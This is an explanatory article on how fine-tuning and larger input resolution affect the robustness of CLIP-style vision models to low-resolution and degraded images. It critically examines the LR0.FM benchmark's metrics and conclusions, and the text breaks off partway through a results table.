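# How fine-tuning and higher input resolution affect the robustness of vision models to degraded images

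## Background: fine-tuning, input resolution and measures of robustness

Many image-recognition systems start from a vision foundation model, a large neural network that a laboratory trains once on a broad collection of images and that others reuse for many tasks. Two common ways to adapt the network are fine-tuning, which trains it further on examples of the new task, and raising its input resolution, which adjusts it to accept larger images. Both usually improve accuracy on clear photographs. Robustness is a separate property, the degree to which accuracy holds up when the test images differ from the training images, for instance because distance, blur or heavy compression has removed detail. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 released networks on images shrunk to as little as 16×16 pixels and reported that fine-tuned networks and networks with larger inputs were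 less robust. The significance of this finding depends on what the adaptation changed inside the network and on the robustness measure used, since different measures can rank two models in opposite orders.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

The usual design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). In the 2025 comparison, 61 of the 66 networks are vision transformers or modifications of them. The transformer, an architecture from language processing, takes a sequence of vectors and lets each one draw information from every other in a step called self-attention. If each pixel were a separate vector, there would be too many pairs to process, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length.

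So the network cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch the way a language model treats a word. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives

N = HW / P²

patches. At 224×224 pixels and P = 16, that is a grid of 14×14, or 196 patches. Each one holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a single learned linear map turns into one vector. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where in the image the patch came from. At the start of training these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Convolutional networks, the older design, have this built in, since they slide small filters across the image at every layer.

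The network processes one extra vector along with the patches, and a classifier uses that vector's final state as a summary of the image. In a name such as ViT-L/14, "L" stands for "Large" (24 layers and roughly 300 million weights), and 14 is the side length of each patch in pixels.

### Classification without task training

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that can classify images without the labelled examples of every class that a classifier normally needs. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which map pictures and sentences to vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of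 matching images and texts and lowers it for all mismatched combinations.

In zero-shot classification, one writes a sentence for each candidate class, such as "A photo of a lemon", encodes the sentences and the photograph, and picks the class whose sentence encoding is closest to the photograph's. With image encoder g, text encoder h and sentence s_j for class j, the prediction for a photograph x is the j that maximises ⟨g(x), h(s_j)⟩. On ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 object classes, using a sentence template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 templates raised it by another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

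In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) write the zero-shot classifier as f(x) = g(x)ᵀW, where the columns of the matrix W are the text vectors. This is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come from text. A fine-tuned CLIP has the same form, so researchers can test one network before and after further training, on the same images and classes, and attribute the difference to the training.

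### What adaptation changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in both the encoder g and the classifier W. Linear probing keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a new final classifier, so it can reweigh the features that pre-training produced but cannot alter them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) attributes some of the accuracy that full fine-tuning loses on unfamiliar images to distortion of the pre-trained features. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for evaluating CLIP because full fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset, which can hide the failures of pre-training.

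Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, sits between the two. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft to save memory when adapting large language models. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the pre-trained network, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and trains an addition to it, so that the layer computes with

W₀ + BA,

where B has size d×r, A has size r×k, and the rank r is small. The number of trainable weights falls from dk to r(d + k). For a 1024×1024 matrix and r = 8 that means 16,384 weights in place of 1,048,576, or 1.6%. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted network is at first identical to the original, and afterwards one can add BA into W₀ and run the network at no extra cost.

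Hu and colleagues tested LoRA only on language models, but its algebra does not depend on language, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that it also suits vision architectures. LoRA changes the features inside the network even though the stored matrix W₀ is frozen, because the layer's output still changes. The rank limits what form the change can take in each layer. As the rank rises and LoRA covers more of the matrices, the method approaches full fine-tuning.

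### Input resolution and source resolution

In this literature, "resolution" can mean two different things, which are often confused. Input resolution is the size in pixels to which a model's software resizes every image before the network processes it. Source resolution is the size in pixels at which a camera recorded the image, or to which someone later reduced it, and it limits the detail the image can hold.

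Suppose a security camera captures a distant face as a crop of 32×32 pixels, and the recognition network takes 224×224 images. The software enlarges the crop sevenfold in each direction by interpolation, which fills each gap with a blend of nearby values. The network receives 50,176 pixels, but all of them are computed from the original 1,024, so the image has gained no detail. If the network divides its input into patches of 14×14 pixels, each patch of the enlarged crop covers 2×2 original pixels, whereas a patch from a sharp photograph would hold 196 distinct pixels.

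If a network with the same patch size takes 336×336 instead, the same crop spreads over 576 patches rather than 256, and each patch covers fewer than two original pixels. The larger input adds no detail to this image. For a photograph recorded at 1,000 pixels or more, however, shrinking it to 336 discards less detail than shrinking it to 224. This is a good reason to expect larger inputs to help on clean, detailed images, but it gives no reason to expect the same on small ones.

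Benchmarks vary the resolution of the source image and keep the model's input size fixed. Pathak and colleagues reduced ordinary test images to 16×16, 32×32, 64×64 or 128×128 pixels with bicubic interpolation, a smooth resizing method, and then resized them to each model's input size in the usual way. This isolates the loss of detail well, but small crops from real cameras tend to contain sensor noise and compression artefacts too.

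Training practice may matter here as well as image content. In 2021, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP did slightly worse than a strong convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of very small images. They guessed in passing that this was partly because CLIP's training never varied the scale of the images.

### Moving a model to a larger input

A vision transformer's layers can process a longer sequence of patches without modification, but its position embeddings must be resized. A network with 14-pixel patches and a 224-pixel input has 256 learned embeddings, one for each cell of a 16×16 grid. At 336 pixels it needs 576, for a 24×24 grid. The standard solution, from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, keeps the patch size fixed and enlarges the grid of embeddings by interpolation, so that each new position receives a blend of the learned vectors around it. Brief training at the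 new size then lets the rest of the network adjust. Their ImageNet results came from models fine-tuned at 512 and 518 pixels. At 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches, the sequence has 1,024 patches.

OpenAI made the best-known CLIP model in much this way, training ViT-L/14 for 32 epochs (passes through the training data) and then for one more at 336 pixels. Radford and colleagues likened the extra epoch to the method of *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), which retrains only the last parts of a convolutional network for a new image size. That epoch used CLIP's own pre-training data, so it was a milder intervention than fine-tuning on a task. But the two released versions of ViT-L/14 still differ in both input size and amount of training, so comparing them cannot by itself separate the two effects.

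### The test sets

Most of the standard tests descend from ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation images usually serve as the clean reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from those images by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
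- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Pixelation is the corruption most similar to the 32×32 crop, since it appears when software enlarges a low-resolution image. Nine of the 15 corruptions (the three kinds of noise, the four blurs, pixelation and JPEG) degrade an image in the sense that matters here, by losing detail or adding noise. The others, such as snow, fog and changes of contrast, alter the image in different ways, so results for single corruptions are a better measure of robustness to degraded images than an average over all 15. Two scores labelled "ImageNet-C" may also not be comparable, because papers use different versions of the benchmark and different metrics. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, uses a 19-corruption version and reports plain mean accuracy instead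 of the original score.

ImageNet-C is artificial, but a second family of tests, the natural shifts, consists of collected images that have not been altered. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) presented ImageNet-V2, about 10,000 new photographs gathered by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It holds 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes (paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos, origami), collected mainly from Flickr. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) contributed ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. Its sketch-like images match the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*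 (2021) describes its images as supplied by crowd workers, with controls for background, object rotation and viewpoint.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded labelled photographs and discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures. The filter left 8,925, a second pass for variety left 1,452, and they picked 80 of these by hand. The whole set has 7,500 images in 200 classes.

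None of these five sets tests how models handle poor image quality. The graduate students who selected the ImageNet-A pictures chose clear ones, and their own accuracy on the set was around 90% by the paper's estimate. ImageNet-V2 consists of clean internet photographs, as *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out. Sketches lack colour and surface texture, but their lines can be sharp. So when fine-tuning lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, it has made the model worse with unfamiliar styles or viewpoints. A separate test is needed to show whether the same model also copes worse with blur or pixelation.

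In 2020, researchers disagreed about how well robustness to artificial image changes predicts robustness to natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that it did so weakly at best. In response, *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced, among other things, Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 Flickr photographs that were blurred when taken. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C, from larger models to varied data augmentation, also helped on these photographs. The two results can be reconciled, because performance on synthetic blur can predict performance on real blur without predicting much about performance on sketches or odd viewpoints. ImageNet-C is therefore a reasonable proxy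 for robustness to degraded images, though the check involved only 1,000 pictures and one type of damage.

### Four measures and two models

Suppose model A classifies 70% of clean images and 35% of degraded ones correctly, while model B classifies 76% and 37% correctly. The table shows which model is more robust by each of the common measures. In it, acc₁ is accuracy on clean images, acc₂ is accuracy on shifted or degraded ones, and E is an error rate (100% minus accuracy). Two rows need assumptions, which are explained below.

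| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shift | acc₂ | 35% | 37% | B |
| Relative robustness | acc₂ / acc₁ | 50.0% | 48.7% | A |
| Effective robustness | acc₂ − β(acc₁) | 0 points | −5.2 points | A |
| Corruption error (lower is better) | E / E of a reference network | 81% | 79% | B |

Someone choosing a model for a blurry camera feed should choose B, because accuracy under shift is what matters for that use. Relative robustness is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps under shift. Pathak and colleagues write this ratio as 1 − (acc₁ − acc₂)/acc₁, where acc₁ is clean accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. B is worse by this measure, although it recognises more of the degraded images.

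B has the lower ratio because its clean accuracy, the denominator, is six points higher, so it would need 38% on degraded images to match A. A model that improves from 70% to 76% on clean images and stays at exactly 35% on degraded ones drops from 50% to 46.1%, although it has lost no accuracy on either. Since fine-tuning and larger inputs usually raise clean accuracy, they can lower relative robustness in the same way, and readers of a paper that reports only the ratio can't tell whether accuracy on either kind of image fell. The ratio also favours models that are close to guessing on clean images, because they have little accuracy to lose, so Pathak and colleagues add a corrected and a weighted score. Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" for a difference, the accuracy under shift of a modified model minus that of the unmodified one. By their definition, going from A to B would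 be a gain of two points.

Effective robustness is their attempt to take clean accuracy out of the comparison. Their own illustration has the same structure as the table: one model falls from 80% to 75%, another from 90% to 76%, and the second is ahead on the shifted images although it lost far more. They plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under shift for 78 standard models trained on ImageNet, and found that the points lay close to a straight line once both axes used the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. That line gives β(acc₁), the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a model's clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance above or below it:

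ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and nearly as good for ObjectNet (0.95). However, the score depends on how accurate the line is. B's entry in the table assumes a line through A with a slope of one on the logit scale, which predicts 42.2% for a model with B's clean accuracy. If the true slope were below about 0.28, B would score higher than A. Taori and colleagues warn that the baseline may follow a different trend for other shifts and may depend on the architecture. A study of 16×16 images therefore cannot use the ImageNet-V2 line and has to fit its own from enough comparable models.

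The last row comes from ImageNet-C. For a corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hard corruptions from dominating the average. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions. It is usually given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. The table assumes a reference network that gets 80% of the degraded images wrong, but B would still score better with any other figure, because both models' errors are divided by the same number. The mCE is in effect another measure of accuracy under shift, and it improves when a model becomes more accurate overall.

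For this reason Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE, which measures how much a model deteriorates by subtracting the clean error from each term before dividing. Progress in the 2010s from AlexNet to ResNet-50 cut the clean error from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100 to 76.7, but judged by the relative mCE, robustness itself seemed, if anything, to have declined. On some individual corruptions, a model with a lower clean error than AlexNet even made more mistakes than AlexNet did. VGG-11, a convolutional network, had a clean error of 31.0%, well below AlexNet's 43.5%, but a corruption error of 107 on pixelated images, where AlexNet's is 100 by definition.

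## Comparisons of released models on low-resolution images

VGG-11, which had trouble with pixelated images, dates from the 2010s. LR0.FM runs a similar test of zero-shot classification on 66 much newer networks. Pathak and colleagues reported that fine-tuned networks and networks with larger inputs are less robust, that larger networks are more robust, and that the quality of the pre-training data matters more than its quantity. Pre-training has by far the largest effect in their figures. The best-matched pair of networks with different input sizes differs by only one or two points. The fine-tuning result depends heavily on two data sets on which several of the models performed close to chance.

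### Networks, images and procedure

The networks come from ten families, all of which match images with text in roughly the way CLIP does.

| Family | Networks | Image-text pairs in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 9 | 400 million |
| OpenCLIP | 8 | 1 to 5 billion |
| MetaCLIP | 8 | 400 million to 2.5 billion |
| EVA-CLIP | 8 | 400 million to 2 billion |
| SigLIP | 8 | 10 billion |
| BLIP | 8 | 14 to 129 million |
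| CLIPA | 7 | 1 to 2 billion |
| ALBEF | 4 | 4 to 14 million |
| CoCa | 3 | 2 billion |
| M2-Encoder | 3 | 6 billion |

OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, CLIPA and SigLIP reuse CLIP's vision transformer with small modifications and different training data. EVA-CLIP adds newer techniques such as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. M2-Encoder builds on CoCa. ALBEF and BLIP are older, were trained on far less data, and let image and text vectors influence each other inside the network.

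The 15 test sets are ImageNet, four variants of it with natural distribution shifts (ImageNet-V2, -R, -Sketch and -A) and ten other datasets. Caltech101 contains everyday objects, SUN397 contains scenes, UCF101 contains human actions, DTD contains textures and EuroSAT contains satellite images labeled by land use. Food101, Stanford Cars, FGVC Aircraft, Oxford Pets and Flowers102 each test fine distinctions within a single category. The number of classes ranges from 10 in EuroSAT to 1,000 in ImageNet.

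The software shrinks each test image to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels a side, then enlarges it to the network's input size. The text prompts are the same at every resolution, although a few of the ImageNet templates mention poor quality ("a low resolution photo of a ..."). The clean score is the same network's score on images that skip the shrinking step. Input sizes in the benchmark range from 224 to 512 pixels, so networks with larger inputs get sharper clean images and lose more detail when the images are shrunk to 16 pixels.

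EVA-CLIP's ViT-B/16 shows a typical decline. Its accuracy, averaged over the 15 datasets, is 69.6% on clean images, 68.8% at 128 pixels, 65.2% at 64, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16, so most of the loss occurs below 64 pixels. Many of the errors are near misses, such as a bald eagle in place of a vulture or a balloon in place of a bubble. Pathak and colleagues took this as a sign that the pre-trained weights remain useful at low resolution, and proposed a remedy, LR-TK0, that keeps those weights frozen.

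### A correction for models that are close to guessing

Relative robustness, accuracy on the small images divided by clean accuracy, is misleading when a model barely works on clean images. The smallest ALBEF, pre-trained on 4 million image-text pairs, correctly classifies 2.7% of the clean photographs in FGVC Aircraft, which has 100 classes, so random guessing would give 1%. At 16 pixels its accuracy is 1.0%, no better than guessing. Its relative robustness is still 37%, and Pathak and colleagues note that scores around 40% are among the highest at this resolution.

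Their correction multiplies the ratio by a factor that goes to zero as clean accuracy approaches chance:

Γ = γ × (1 − exp(−200E²)).

Here γ is relative robustness and E is clean accuracy minus chance accuracy, both written as fractions. For ALBEF on Aircraft, E = 0.027 − 0.010 = 0.017, so 200E² is about 0.058 and the factor is 0.056, which lowers the score from 37.1% to 2.1%. In their conference slides, Pathak and colleagues compare this with a BLIP ViT-B/16 whose accuracy falls from 4.8% to 1.8% on the same images. The plain ratio is nearly the same for both models (36.9% for BLIP), but BLIP's corrected score is 9.3%.

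The constant 200 determines how quickly the correction fades as clean accuracy rises above chance. It is a judgement call, a middle value between 100 and 500. A model 5 points above chance on clean images keeps 39% of its ratio, one at 10 points keeps 86%, and one at 15 points keeps 99%. Above 15 points, the corrected and plain scores are practically the same.

However, E depends only on clean accuracy, so the correction is the same whether or not the model is still above chance on the small images. This produces some strange results. On EuroSAT, where guessing gives 10%, the same small ALBEF scores 19.4% on clean images and 7.7% at 16 pixels. Its plain ratio is 39.8%, and its corrected score is still 32.9%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies before dividing would have given a negative number.

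### The weighted average over data sets

Each network has 15 robustness scores, which are usually averaged. Pathak and colleagues objected that averaging effectively leaves some data sets out of the final comparison, "as if these datasets aren't present". They ranked the 66 networks by average score and compared that ranking with the one on each data set, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The overall ranking matched the one on ImageNet almost perfectly (0.99), but the correlation was 0.56 with ImageNet-A and only 0.26 with EuroSAT.

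To fix this they gave each data set d a weight w and computed

weighted average = Σ w_d Γ_d / Σ w_d.

An optimisation program chose the weights to maximise a sum of rank correlations with five datasets. The correlations with ImageNet-A and EuroSAT counted fully, and those with ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and DTD were multiplied by 0.95. The correlation rose to 0.49 with EuroSAT and to 0.68 with ImageNet-A, while the mean correlation over all datasets fell from 0.89 to 0.87.

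The resulting weights are uneven. EuroSAT has a weight of 1.00, ImageNet-A 0.97 and Aircraft 0.82, and these three make up 62% of the total. ImageNet has 0.16, and Food101, Caltech101, UCF101 and ImageNet-R have 0.01 each. A ten-point gain on EuroSAT raises a network's weighted average by 2.2 points, but the same gain on ImageNet raises it by only a third of a point.

Giving EuroSAT a large weight would be fine if it were an especially good test of robustness, but the procedure never checks this because it is based only on agreement between rankings. A data set can disagree with the others because it captures something they miss or because some of its scores are close to noise, and it gets a large weight in either case. Pathak and colleagues warn that the weighted average is better suited to comparing models than to measuring how robust a model is, and they report both averages. They fitted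 the weights at 16 pixels and found that these also worked at 32 but lost their advantage at 64 and 128.

### Size, architecture and training data

The CLIP family shows how much the conclusions depend on which average is used. In the table, RN50 and RN50x64 are convolutional networks, and the rest are vision transformers. The scores are percentages.

| CLIP network | Parameters | Simple average, 32 px | Weighted average, 32 px | Simple average, 16 px | Weighted average, 16 px |
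|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 102M | 32.8 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 17.2 |
| RN50x64 | 623M | 44.2 | 35.1 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 151M | 52.4 | 44.5 | 19.4 | 16.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 150M | 53.0 | 44.9 | 21.0 | 19.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428M | 63.4 | 51.4 | 25.7 | 18.2 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 428M | 61.1 | 50.7 | 24.4 | 17.8 |

At 32 pixels, larger networks rank higher within each architecture on both averages, and the transformers rank above the convolutional networks, including one with four times as many parameters as ViT-B/16. At 16 pixels, the simple average gives the same order, but the weighted average puts ViT-B/16 above ViT-L/14, and RN50 above both RN50x64 and ViT-B/32. Pathak and colleagues found that larger models were more robust on average across all ten families. There is little reason to doubt this general trend, but at the lowest resolution it can reverse within a family depending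 on which data sets are weighted most heavily.

Pre-training makes a much bigger difference than input size. The ViT-B/16 networks of EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP all have about 150 million parameters and similar clean accuracy (69.6%, 69.4% and 70.4%). At 16 pixels, their accuracy is 28.1%, 23.4% and 24.8%. EVA-CLIP and MetaCLIP are 4.7 points apart at this resolution, which the 0.2-point difference in their clean accuracy cannot explain. OpenAI's own ViT-B/16 has a simple average of 21.0 at 16 pixels, compared with 33.4 for OpenCLIP's and 38.0 for EVA-CLIP's. These gaps are 12 and 17 points, while the two versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14 that differ in input size are only 1.3 points apart at 16 pixels.

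It is less clear which aspect of pre-training matters. Pathak and colleagues credit data quality, mainly because networks trained on DataComp-1B generally beat those trained on LAION-2B, which has at least 500 million more image-text pairs. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pairs, and M2-Encoder, trained on 6 billion, also did worse than several model families trained on far less data. This is decent evidence against quantity as the main factor. But the comparison did not measure quality directly, and networks from different developers differ in training recipe as well as in data. OpenCLIP performs about as well as EVA-CLIP at 150 and 430 million parameters but worse among the largest networks, so the advantage of a recipe may depend on scale.

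### CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 and 336 pixels

The two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 make the cleanest test of input size, because they have the same architecture, the same number of parameters and the same training data. The version with the larger input scores lower at every resolution. By the simple average the figures are:

- 128 pixels: 97.1 for the 224-pixel version, 96.1 for the 336-pixel version
- 64 pixels: 87.1 and 85.7
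- 32 pixels: 63.4 and 61.1
- 16 pixels: 25.7 and 24.4

The gap is between 1.0 and 2.3 points. On the weighted average, which Pathak and colleagues introduced as the better way to rank models, it shrinks to 0.7 points at 32 pixels and 0.4 at 16. For comparison, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 adds 10.4 points to the simple average at 32 pixels and 4.7 at 16.

Part of the gap may come only from the ratio's denominator, clean accuracy, since OpenAI trained the 336-pixel version to do better on clean images. The table with these scores doesn't list either version's accuracy. If we assume that the 224-pixel version gets 70% of clean images right, and treat the average ratio as if it came from a single data set, a clean gain of 0.8 points would explain the whole gap at 128 pixels. The gain would have to be 1.1 points at 64 pixels, 2.6 at 32, and 3.6 at 16.

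If the true gain were one point, the larger-input version would be about as accurate as the other version at 128 and 64 pixels, one point less accurate at 32 and 0.6 points less accurate at 16. Those losses would be real, but too small to matter much to someone choosing between the two for a mixture of sharp and blurry pictures.

OpenAI trained the 336-pixel version for one extra epoch, which may also contribute to the gap. Isolating the effect of that training would require a third network trained for a thirty-third epoch at 224 pixels. One more pass over familiar data seems unlikely to change much, but even a small change could produce a gap this small.

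Pathak and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two CLIP versions comes from greater enlargement, since software must stretch a 16-pixel image further to fill a 336-pixel input. They consider this explanation likely but did not test it. Their results do show that scores depend on how the images are resized and prepared. For a comparison with super-resolution software, which tries to restore missing detail, they prepared the images for EVA-CLIP's ViT-B/16 differently. Its simple average at 16 pixels was 34.1, against 38.0 in the main results. The network, data sets and nominal resolution were the same, so preparation alone moved the score by three times the gap between the two CLIP versions.

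The benchmark also compares versions with different input sizes in nine groups of networks from five families: CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP, CLIPA and EVA-CLIP. The versions with larger inputs were "generally" less robust, so there may be exceptions. Agreement across several developers makes it unlikely that the CLIP result is a fluke. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because clean accuracy affects the ratio in the same way in all nine groups, and any version that its developers adapted to a larger size has also had extra training.

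### Fine-tuned versions of ALBEF and BLIP

The evidence against fine-tuning comes from a plot of weighted averages at 16 pixels for ALBEF, two sizes of BLIP and one CoCa model. Each appears with and without fine-tuning on COCO or Flickr, two collections of captioned photographs. The fine-tuned versions score lower. Pathak and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned ALBEF and BLIP models are less robust on EuroSAT and Aircraft, which lowers their averages.

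Their appendix has the data to check this for Aircraft. The table below gives clean accuracy, accuracy at 16 pixels, the plain ratio and the corrected score, all in percent. The ALBEF versions were pre-trained on 14 million image-text pairs and the BLIP versions on 129 million.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 16 px | Plain ratio | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 3.6 | 1.2 | 33.6 | 4.2 |
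| ALBEF, tuned on COCO | 6.1 | 1.6 | 27.1 | 11.0 |
| ALBEF, tuned on Flickr | 5.7 | 1.8 | 31.7 | 11.3 |
| BLIP ViT-B/16 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 31.7 | 4.6 |
| BLIP ViT-B/16, tuned on COCO | 5.3 | 1.4 | 26.6 | 8.3 |
| BLIP ViT-B/16, tuned on Flickr | 4.8 | 1.8 | 36.9 | 9.3 |
| BLIP ViT-L/16 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 37.6 | 11.9 |
| BLIP ViT-L/16, tuned on Flickr | 5.9 | 1.9 | 31.8 | 12.4 |

Four of the five tuned versions are less robust than the network they came from by the plain ratio, but all five are more robust by the corrected score. The weighted average uses the corrected score, so on these figures Aircraft moves the tuned networks higher in the plot. For ALBEF tuned on COCO, the rise from 4.2 to 11.0 adds about 1.2 points to the weighted average.

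Neither result is strong evidence about robustness. Tuning raised clean accuracy on Aircraft in every case, which lowers the ratio, and it moved the networks further from chance, which reduces the correction. Accuracy at 16 pixels rose slightly in four cases and fell by 0.1 points in the fifth. Of the 3,333 test images, ALBEF classified about 40 correctly at 16 pixels before tuning on COCO and about 53 afterwards, while guessing would get about 33 right. Both models can barely recognise an aircraft at any resolution, so a difference of 13 images is too small to support a conclusion.

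If Aircraft does not lower the weighted average, other data sets must, and EuroSAT has the largest weight. Untuned ALBEF scores 17.4% on clean EuroSAT images and 17.3% at 16 pixels. With ten classes, that is only seven points better than guessing, but the plain ratio is 99% because the accuracy barely changes. The correction lowers it to 66%, which is still very high for this resolution. At 128 pixels, ALBEF scores 20.7%, higher than on clean images, for a plain ratio of 119%. Since its accuracy rises when the images get worse, ALBEF is probably not extracting much information even from the clean ones.

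Almost any improvement on clean EuroSAT images would give a tuned version a lower corrected score than the untuned network's 66. Suppose tuning raised clean accuracy to 30% and accuracy at 16 pixels to 18%. The tuned network would be better on both, but its corrected score would be 60. If the score fell by 30 points, the weighted average would lose 6.6 points, several times what Aircraft adds. The appendix table covers models less than 15 points above chance, and for EuroSAT it lists only untuned ALBEF networks, which suggests that the tuned ones had higher clean accuracy there. But the table gives no EuroSAT figures for the tuned networks, so they may also have lost accuracy on the small images.

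The CoCa network could be more informative than the others because it was pre-trained on two billion pairs and its predictions are less likely to be guesses. However, the paper's explanation omits this network, and one network with one kind of tuning can't support a general claim.

The fine-tuned and untuned versions may also differ in input size. The benchmark runs every network at its own input size, and the list of sizes includes 384 pixels, but the main paper does not state which size each ALBEF and BLIP version uses. If the fine-tuned versions take larger images, the plot combines the effect of fine-tuning with the effect that Pathak and colleagues attribute to input size.

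The type of tuning also limits what one can conclude. ALBEF's pre-training data already included COCO, so tuning it on COCO means more training on photographs it had seen before. This is very different from the usual case, in which someone trains a network on labelled examples of the task it will be used for. Having 66 networks doesn't solve the problem, because the tuned versions come only from ALBEF, BLIP and CoCa, and ALBEF and BLIP also have the smallest pre-training sets in the benchmark. Comparing all tuned with all untuned networks would therefore largely compare older models trained on little data with newer ones trained on a lot.

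### Later comparisons

No published study appears to repeat or dispute the 66-network comparison. The closest study, by Tu and colleagues, tested other kinds of image damage. According to the summary in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), it evaluated 84 CLIP models under ten types of corruption and found that the image encoder's architecture strongly affects sensitivity to blur. It also found that fine-tuning can reduce shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and surface texture indicate different classes. Lower shape bias could plausibly lead to errors on blurred images, where fine texture disappears first, but it is not a direct measure of accuracy on them.

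*Res-Bench* (2025) tested multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images. It found that models that process images at their native size generally reached higher peak accuracy, while models that also use thumbnails were more stable and did comparatively better on small images. The CLIP pair showed the same pattern of a higher peak and a steeper fall, so the same question about the denominator applies here.

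*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reduced test images to 64×64 pixels. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which adjusts the number of patches to the size of the image, dropped to 8.68%. LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision, which enlarges every image to a fixed size, declined more gradually. The paper attributes this difference to enlargement preserving some of the important structure, whereas a small image at its original size gives the network too few patches. This seems to conflict with the idea that enlargement hurts CLIP at 336 pixels. Both could be true if a network does best on small images when they fill about as many patches as it saw during most of its training, but neither study tested this. Qwen and LLaMA also differ in size, training data and language model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* acknowledges the same problem in its own comparison, where models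 that handle resolution differently also differ in scale and numerical precision.

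## Experiments that test a model before and after fine-tuning

In 2021, Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe on ImageNet for their best CLIP model. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy under natural shifts fell slightly. Comparing the same model before and after training avoids the differences in architecture and pre-training data that complicate comparisons of released models.

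Losses were larger in later experiments with full fine-tuning. In the best-documented case, CLIP's accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and unusual viewpoints fell by between 3 and 15 percentage points after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Some experiments produced losses of more than 30 points, but a different training algorithm reduced these to a few points. There is much less evidence on blurred, noisy or pixelated images, but in the most direct comparison, fine-tuning on ImageNet appears to make CLIP better at recognising them.

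### CLIP before and after training on ImageNet

*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two sizes of CLIP before and after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16, and the last column gives the change in percentage points for ViT-B/32.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change | Change for ViT-B/32 |
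|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 80.7 | +12.4 | +12.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.4 | +8.5 | +8.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 64.0 | −13.6 | −12.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 45.1 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| ObjectNet | 54.0 | 49.1 | −4.9 | −5.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1 | 35.2 | −14.9 | −11.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 58.4 | 52.8 | −5.6 | −4.5 |

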